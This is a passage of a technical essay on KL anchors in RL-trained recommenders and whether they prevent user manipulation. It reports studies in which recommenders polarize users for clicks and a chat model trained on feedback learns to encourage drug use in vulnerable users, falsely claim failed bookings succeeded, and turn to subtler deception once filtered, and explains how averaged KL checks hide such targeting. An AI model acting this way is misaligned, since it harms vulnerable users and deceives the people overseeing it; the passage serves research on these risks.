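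Few developers of recommenders have published results at several anchor strengths. Those who have did not agree on the best one.

| Study | Coefficient | Values tried | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | KL penalty | 1.0, lower weights, and no penalty | 1.0 |
| Tan and colleagues | KL penalty | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 | Small weights, though too small a weight hurt; they adopted 0.001 |
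| *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations* | β in DPO | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 1 |

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a generative recommender with one general decoder and several specialists, for goals such as sharing and watch time. RL trains the watch-time specialist, with the general decoder as its reference policy. With a KL penalty weight of 1.0, the specialist retrieved the most videos of the kind that users watch for a long time and had the highest share of valid outputs. Both measures fell gradually as the weight decreased, and removing the penalty led to a severe collapse. The developers concluded that the reference should constrain the policy throughout RL instead of serving only as a starting point.

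Tan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Small weights generally gave better accuracy on industrial products, and the team chose 0.001, a thousandth of the weight that worked best in the other system.

The difference between the two rewards could explain much of this. Tan and colleagues rewarded an exact match with the next product in the log, which their test also measures, so the policy had little to exploit. The watch-time specialist instead learned from a continuous reward. Masking also kept Tan's policy from producing invalid outputs, which were part of the other system's collapse.

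A detail of the implementation matters too. Tan and colleagues publish the update that their KL penalty produces. Each token of a candidate gets the weight

A + β · (π₀/π − 1),

where A is the advantage, π₀ the token's probability under the reference policy, and π its current probability. When training has promoted a token far beyond the reference, π₀/π is close to zero and the penalty contributes about −β. It can never contribute more than that against a promotion, whether the reference probability was one in a hundred or one in a billion. When training has demoted a token, the ratio and the penalty can grow without limit.

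Averaged over samples from the policy, the penalty's part of the update is

Σ π · β · (π₀/π − 1) · ∇ln π = β · Σ π₀ · ∇ln π,

because Σ π · ∇ln π is always zero. The right-hand side is the gradient of −β · KL(π₀ ‖ π). The training objective lists KL(π ‖ π₀), the direction that makes rare items expensive to promote, but the update follows the other direction. The reason is that the estimate treats the sampled candidates as fixed and ignores how the penalty should change which items the policy samples. In effect, this KL penalty is a likelihood anchor, with the weaker protection against reward hacking that this implies. Tan and colleagues generate candidates with beam search instead of random sampling, so the averaged result holds only approximately for them, but the limit of β per token holds exactly. Other systems that combine GRPO with a KL penalty may share this property if they use the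 same estimate.

Under this formula, a weight of 1.0 lets the penalty cancel an advantage of about 1, which is typical in GRPO, while a weight of 0.001 can cancel only an advantage of 0.001. If *Multi-Decoder OneRec* uses the same estimate, its best setting is roughly where the anchor becomes strong enough to stop a typical promotion.

Tan and colleagues also loosened the anchor by updating the reference policy during training, because they expected the policy to move far from its starting point as it learned about shopping. The low weight and moving reference together restrained the policy very little, which evidently did no harm with their reward.

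They also compared two starting points, which tests the supervised policy itself.

| Hit rate (top ten) | RL from the general language model | RL from the supervised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | 0.1125 | 0.0992 |
| Industrial products | 0.1707 | 0.1546 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.0408 | 0.0499 |

On two of the three datasets, RL did better without supervised training first. A likely reason is that the supervised policy had already concentrated its probability on familiar choices, which left RL with less to learn from. Supervised training did help on the third dataset, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the language model's limited knowledge of local businesses. The largest of these catalogues has about 11,000 items, so the result may not carry over to one with billions.

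*Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) tested four values of β, which sets the strength of the anchor in direct preference optimization, and found that 1 worked best. The paper notes that language-model developers often prefer smaller values, such as 0.1, and explains the difference by saying that a larger β makes a recommender distinguish items more aggressively. This explanation is odd, because a stronger anchor should keep the recommender closer to the supervised policy.

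The explanation is partly right, because β has two effects on the loss. Let Δ be the amount by which training has widened the log-odds between the preferred item and the other one. The loss then pushes Δ upwards with a force of

β / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

At the start, Δ is zero and the force is β/2, so β = 1 pushes ten times as hard as β = 0.1. The force also fades sooner with a larger β, and β = 0.1 pushes harder once the odds have grown by a factor of about 23. In a short training run, β = 1 can therefore move the policy further, even though it is supposed to hold the policy closer. Optimizers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, remove some of this effect. Even so, a sweep of β in DPO doesn't cleanly measure the strength of the anchor unless the developers also report how far the policy moved.

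*On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024), which introduced the variant with several alternatives, tried an even wider range of β, from 0.1 to 5, and measured both the validity and accuracy of the outputs. It used β = 1 when varying the number of alternatives, while Tan and colleagues later ran the same method as a baseline with β = 0.1. The field has not settled on a value for β, and a comparison between methods can depend on the one used for the baseline.

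The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* uses an anchor for another purpose, to preserve its recommender's abilities as a general language model. The developers kept a strict KL penalty during RL, with a reward of 1 if a generated answer contained the right item and 0 otherwise. Recommendation quality improved throughout training. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.4% on a hard test of general knowledge, compared with 72.4% for the Qwen3 model it was built from. The published results don't show how much of this loss occurred before RL. The penalty keeps the model close to its pre-RL version, so it can prevent further losses but can't restore abilities lost in earlier training.

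### Search as a hidden anchor

RL can only promote items that appear among the candidates. Most of these systems find candidates with beam search, so a good item whose first token is unlikely never receives a reward. This keeps the policy near its starting point regardless of the KL weight.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) loosened this restraint at Tencent in *Spend Search Where It Pays*. They kept a KL weight of 0.001 and trained a small extra network to estimate how promising each partial sequence is. The search then focuses on sequences it estimates to be promising and whose next token is uncertain. On Amazon's industrial products, replacing beam search with this search while keeping the same trained policy raised the best reward among 64 candidates by 7.5% and the hit rate in the top ten by 2.2%. In a five-day online test on 5% of traffic in WeChat Channels, a video service, the full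 method raised the value of sales from advertising by 1.23% over GRPO with beam search.

The network that guides the search was trained partly on how similar each candidate is to the logged product. When Tan and colleagues used that similarity as the reward, accuracy collapsed. A flawed score seems to do less damage when the system uses it only to choose which candidates to examine, and chooses which ones to promote on some other basis.

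These results suggest that beam search had been keeping the policies too close to familiar items, at least judged by sales and next-item accuracy. They also mean that two systems with the same KL weight can differ considerably in how free they are to move away from those items.

### Does staying close favour popular items?

Before generative recommenders, researchers had tried *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy entirely on old logs. To avoid trusting predictions about rarely seen choices, these methods either keep the policy close to the behaviour policy or lower the estimated value of anything the logs seldom contain. In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Chongming Gao and colleagues (2023) found that this caution promotes items and categories that are already popular and suppresses the rest. (The Matthew effect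 is the tendency of the rich to get richer.)

For example, suppose two videos both have an observed click rate of 10%, but the old system showed one 10,000 times and the other 100 times. The standard errors are 0.3 and 3 percentage points. A cautious method that subtracts two standard errors scores the first video at 9.4% and the second at 4%. The second video then gets fewer views, so its click rate remains uncertain.

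If the reward model scores two items equally, a plain KL penalty keeps their odds exactly as they were under the reference policy, so the more popular item's advantage doesn't grow. Combining the penalty with cautious scores does increase that advantage. With β = 0.05 and the cautious scores above, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by exp(0.054/0.05), or about 2.9, so a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 290 to 1.

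Chongming Gao and colleagues proposed relaxing a recommender's caution about departing from its logged data in situations where the old system had shown a wide variety of items. This indirectly discourages recommendations that lead to situations with less variety. In their experiments, the method reduced the Matthew effect, in which popular items are recommended more and more, while still capturing users' interests.

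The live tests of anchored generative recommenders are more encouraging. Zou and colleagues report that GenRec increased the exposure of rarely seen products by 10%, clicks on them by 16% and transactions by 13%. In the test of restricted GRPO updates described above, users saw and clicked on products from more categories than before. Semantic IDs may be part of the reason, because they let the model apply what it has learned about similar products to a rare one.

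These gains come from comparing a new system with an old one, and the two differ in much more than the anchor. GenRec's anchor uses only clicked and ordered products, which excludes any product that nobody has seen. OneRec-V2, whose reward came from recorded play time, cut views of new videos by more than a third on both of Kuaishou's apps. None of the live tests compares how often anchored and unanchored policies show rare items.

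## Could an anchored recommender still learn to manipulate its users?

The live tests of anchored recommenders measured watch time, clicks and sales. A recommender could raise all three while leaving its users worse off, and manipulating them is the most worrying way to do it. An anchored policy could learn to manipulate users during RL despite the anchor, or inherit manipulation from the supervised policy it is anchored to.

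### What counts as manipulation

Every feed influences its users, so influence alone is too broad a test for manipulation. Some researchers have treated any significant change in a user's preferences as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) rejects this definition because tastes also change without a recommender, and people welcome some changes. Someone might ask an app to get them more interested in mathematics, for example. The paper instead describes manipulation along four axes.

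| Axis | Meaning | Example in a video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the user raises the reward in training | People who grow anxious about their health watch more videos about symptoms |
| Intent | The system acts on the incentive systematically, not by accident | The policy reliably shows such videos to the people most likely to react this way |
| Covertness | The user doesn't know how the system is influencing them | The app presents the videos as a reflection of the user's interests |
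| Harm | The user ends up worse off than without the influence | The user sleeps badly and wishes they had never seen the videos |

A system has "intent" here if its behaviour looks like the result of planning toward an objective, whether or not it has a mind. Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion because it is covert. People who are persuaded or coerced know about the influence, but only those who are persuaded agree to it.

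Harm is the hardest axis to measure, because it requires guessing how the person would have fared otherwise. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people directly, for example how much time they want to spend on the app next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. Even this involves value judgments, and platforms have a conflict of interest when people say they want to spend less time.

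A workable definition is that a recommender policy manipulates users if it gains reward by changing their preferences or exploiting their weaknesses in ways they would not endorse. If the reward model merely overrates a dull cooking clip, people skip it, and the next round of feedback lowers its score. But manipulation produces real engagement, so fresh feedback and A/B tests reinforce it. Manipulation is therefore part of the welfare gap, which better predictions can't close.

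### When changing the user pays

A policy rewarded only for the next click gains little reward by changing its users. It can gain more when the reward covers a longer period, as in the following example, which is based on a simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021). One of the paper's simulated users clicks on 40% of left-wing posts, 10% of centrist posts and 10% of right-wing posts. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes this user more likely to click on posts from their own. Suppose that each right-wing post the user sees multiplies the chance of a click on a left-wing post by 1.1, up to a maximum of 75%.

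A policy rewarded only for the next click always shows left-wing posts and gets 12 clicks over 30 recommendations. A policy that shows seven right-wing posts and then only left-wing posts gets about 18. The first right-wing post gets 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing post would, but adds 0.04 clicks to each left-wing post that follows. Provoking the user therefore increases total clicks only if the reward covers at least nine recommendations.

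OneRec's P-Score rates one video for one request, so its RL stage does not directly reward the model for changing what the user will want next month. However, the developers of its successor have said they would prefer to optimize long-term value directly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that many platforms seemed to be considering this switch, partly to reduce clickbait, and warned that it could allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

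They also point out that retraining and tuning can create the same pressure without any long-term reward. If one version of a recommender happens to make people more dependent on the app, it can win an A/B test on time spent even though no training step rewarded dependence.

Exploiting a weakness that someone already has doesn't require a long horizon. A person who struggles with gambling may click on a gambling video immediately, so a policy trained on single clicks can learn to show it.

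### Two simulated recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It made 30 recommendations to each, choosing among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and received a reward for each click. They used tabular Q-learning, a simple form of RL that provably converges to the best policy in a small problem like this one.

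With left-wing and right-wing users, the policy went through three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried different sources to learn the user's side. During the second quarter, it mostly recommended the opposing side, despite the low click rate. In the second half, it recommended the user's own side and benefited from the stronger preference it had created. It did not do this with the centrist user, whom opposing posts could not polarize in this model. The same three phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

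Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarization effect into their simulation, based on field studies in which exposure to opposing views polarized people. The experiment shows that RL can find and exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real users. They also compared the RL policy with a simple rule that recommends at random for ten posts and then sticks with the source that has earned the most clicks, and the rule earned similar rewards. They did not test an anchor, but if a harmless policy earns nearly as much reward as a manipulative one, even a weak anchor to a harmless reference could steer training toward the harmless policy.

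*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes are points on a circle. All users start near 130°. Users choose more predictably at two other points, so a recommender can earn more engagement from them there. The researchers trained one policy for immediate engagement and another with RL for engagement over the whole session, then trained both kinds again with a penalty.

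The penalty applies to changes in the user. It gives each item the user chose three scores, based on the user's tastes at that moment, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The last set of tastes approximates how people would change without a recommender. The penalized policies maximized the sum of the three scores.

| Score of the chosen items | Immediate engagement | RL | Immediate engagement, penalized | RL, penalized |
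|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

RL produced the most engagement by moving users to one region of the circle, where they chose items they would previously have had no interest in. The policy trained for immediate engagement moved users in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept users much closer to their initial tastes, but engagement was 30% lower than with unpenalized RL.

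These results depend on knowing the simulated users' tastes, which no platform does. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore also trained a model of users on 7,500 logged sessions and used it in place of the true users, both to train policies and to evaluate them. With the true users, the penalized policy trained this way scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one scored 3.36. When used for evaluation, the learned model overestimated scores, giving the unpenalized policy in the table 8.91 instead of 6.33, but it still ranked the policies correctly.

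The experiment was built so that RL could earn more reward by shifting users, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say that not every real setting will have this property. Random recommendations are also a debatable baseline for how users would change naturally.

An anchor penalizes changes in the recommendations, and the size of such a change can differ greatly from its effect on the user. Replacing every cooking clip with an equally good one from another channel moves the policy far in KL divergence without changing the user's tastes. A slight increase in videos about extreme dieting adds almost no KL divergence but could change how someone eats.

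### Chat models that targeted a vulnerable minority

The most detailed evidence of targeted manipulation comes from chat models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered topics such as personal problems, booking a trip and political questions, and most lasted only one or two exchanges. The training method was KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between pairs.

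The initial model almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and agree with extreme political views, because the simulated users rewarded this behavior.

In the therapy-style conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage their habits, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. In one test of a model trained with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked for advice. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take a small dose. When it described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model helped him look for alternatives.

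The model learned to identify gameable users even by a cue unrelated to vulnerability, their favourite colour, when that was all that distinguished them from other users. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, it had to tell them apart from the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

One remedy that Williams and colleagues tried resembles OneRec's supervised anchor. They mixed standard safety-training data into every round, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The comparison with OneRec is imperfect because the safety data came from other conversations, while OneRec's supervised data come from the same feed. KTO also has a coefficient β that holds the policy near a reference model, but they set it to 0.1,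 which holds the policy only loosely.

Another remedy was to use a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

These experiments had no real users. A recommender also has fewer ways to manipulate than a chat model, since it can only choose among existing videos and can't write a message tailored to one person's doubts. But it has a long viewing history for each user, which probably makes vulnerable people easier to identify than a few lines of conversation do.

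### Is the supervised policy free of manipulation?

Anchoring a recommender to a supervised policy should limit how much it manipulates users, provided the supervised policy doesn't manipulate them itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that a system can learn manipulation by imitating data that contain it, as language models do when they learn from manipulative text. A recommender's supervised policy learns from feeds that earlier systems selected for engagement, so it may learn manipulation too.

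In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured how such selection changes a feed. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

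The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations), and more partisanship and hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24 standard deviations each). Users felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets (by 0.17 standard deviations). They did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had chosen when asked which tweets they wanted to see. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, also found that the platform amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

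In a newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users after Twitter became X. They describe the engagement that drives such feeds as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

None of this evidence proves manipulation. The Twitter audits show an incentive and some harm, but not that the system acted on a plan. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that angry posts may also spread because of how people share them and what they choose to post. Still, a supervised policy trained on the logs of such a feed would learn to reproduce the amplified anger, whatever its cause. If the developers also remove the shorter half of viewing sessions, as OneRec's developers do, the remaining data are skewed further toward whatever kept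 people watching.

The anchor then makes the problem harder to fix. Suppose rage bait makes up 20% of the supervised policy's recommendations. Halving that share adds 0.04 nats to a KL penalty, and removing it adds 0.22 nats. RL could overcome these small penalties if the reward favoured calmer videos, but a reward based on engagement probably favours rage bait. Under a likelihood anchor, such as OneRec's supervised loss, removing rage bait entirely makes the loss infinite, because the logs still contain those videos.

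A developer could build a better reference by training the supervised policy on users' ratings of how much they value what they see. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by such ratings, anger, partisanship and hostility fell, though people may also have seen more posts they already agreed with. But platforms would have to survey users regularly, and the ratings would cover only a tiny part of a catalogue of billions of videos.

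Williams and colleagues' experiment suggests that a good starting point isn't enough on its own. Their model was close to harmless when training began.

### An average can hide a minority

Developers usually measure KL divergence as an average over users. If a policy diverges from the supervised policy by 5 nats for 2% of users and matches it for the rest, the average is only 0.1 nats. Yet 5 nats is enough to raise the probability of an outcome for those 2% from 0.7% under the supervised policy to 100%.

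For an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 under the supervised policy, the table shows what an average limit of 0.1 nats allows when the policy concentrates its whole budget on some users.

| Share of users who receive the whole budget | KL divergence for each of them (nats) | Highest probability for them | Highest probability across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
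| 10% | 1 | 22% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 5 | 80% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% | 1.1% |

The more narrowly the policy targets people, the less the platform-wide share of gambling videos rises, so a team monitoring that share would see the least change in the case that is worst for the people affected. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues trained a model with 2% gameable users, its sycophancy and toxicity scores in safety tests were no different from the original model's.

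An ordinary KL penalty can produce this targeting without anyone designing it, whenever the reward model can tell users apart. Suppose the supervised policy gives gambling videos a probability of 0.7% for everyone. The reward model scores these videos 0.9 for the 2% of users who struggle with gambling and 0.1 for everyone else, and scores all other videos 0.3. With β = 0.1, the KL-optimal policy multiplies the odds of a gambling video by e⁶, or about 400, for the vulnerable users, which raises its probability to 74%. For everyone else, the probability falls to 0.1%. The KL divergence is 3.1 nats for the vulnerable users and 0.004 nats for the others, so the average over all users is only 0.07 nats.

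In this example, the reward model correctly predicts that these users click on gambling videos more than on anything else, so a better reward model would make the targeting more accurate.

Capping the divergence for each user would close this gap. With a cap of 0.1 nats, the probability of recommending the gambling videos could not exceed 7% for any user. Developers can estimate one user's divergence by sampling recommendations from the trained policy π and averaging ln(π/π₀) over them, where π₀ is the supervised policy. The cap would also restrict harmless personalization, because someone who has just taken up rock climbing needs a feed that the supervised policy would rarely produce.

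### Small changes over many recommendations

The anchor does protect against abrupt manipulation. Suppose the supervised policy shows the same left-wing user left-wing posts 80% of the time and each of the other two kinds 10% of the time. Showing only left-wing posts gives a KL divergence of 0.22 nats per post, or 6.7 nats over 30 posts. Starting with seven right-wing posts adds 2.3 nats for each of those seven, and the total over 30 posts is 21 nats. This strategy gets about six more clicks, but the simpler one scores higher if the KL penalty is more than about 0.4 clicks per nat. A strategy that relied on videos the supervised policy almost never shows would have an even larger KL divergence.

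A patient version of the same strategy is much cheaper.

| Change in the share of right-wing posts | Recommendations needed for seven extra right-wing posts | Total KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | 70 | 3.1 |
| From 10% to 11% | 700 | 0.4 |

The total falls because KL divergence reflects how easily one could tell the two policies apart from their output. Over 700 recommendations, the number of right-wing posts that the supervised policy shows varies by chance by about eight from user to user, so seven extra posts hardly stand out. Whether posts spread this thinly would still change someone's views depends on how long the effect of each one lasts.

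A reference that moves with the policy would make the patient version cheaper still.

A field experiment shows how a small change in a feed can grow through the recommender's own learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a "sleep reminder" campaign that a short-video platform ran to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that the campaign made the recommender show content it would not normally have tried, that users responded strongly, and that the recommender then updated its policy.

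This wasn't clearly manipulation, since users may simply have liked the content. But it led people to stay up later on an app whose operator was trying to get them to sleep. A KL penalty with a frozen reference would probably have dampened the update. A supervised loss on live logs would have amplified it, because the campaign's videos would have entered the logs that the policy learns to imitate.

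### Evidence about lasting change in users

The harm that the simulations assume has been difficult to find in short experiments with real people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments with YouTube videos. In most of them, participants answered questions about politics, and a week later the researchers randomly assigned them a starting video and a recommendation system. Participants answered questions again after watching five videos. The recommendation system changed what people watched and for how long, but it barely changed their political attitudes. The researchers stress that their design doesn't address long-term exposure or people who are particularly susceptible.

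Five videos are too few to reveal a strategy that pays off over weeks, and an average over all participants would hide a strong effect on 2% of them. Those are the two cases that matter most here. In the 2025 journal version of their Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues also say it is unclear whether engagement ranking has lasting effects on attitudes.

A platform's own tests can miss slow changes too. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that an A/B test usually gives the new model to a small group of users, while the old model still shapes most people's behaviour, what creators post, and the data used to train future models. If the new model changes users gradually, or encourages creators to make a different kind of video, much of the effect may appear only after full release.

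None of these studies compares an anchored recommender with an unanchored one. As of October 2026, no public audit or field experiment appears to have made that comparison for any measure of how users change. Outsiders can't easily do so, because they would need to control how the platform trains its models. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that platforms have little reason to publish evidence that their own systems manipulate people.

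A useful version of the experiment would assign users to the two policies for months and train each policy only on data from its own group. It would ask people at the start how they wanted to use the app and at the end whether they were happy with how their habits had changed. It would also have to report results separately for groups identified in advance as vulnerable, such as people with a history of problem gambling. It would need a rule for stopping early if those people came to harm.
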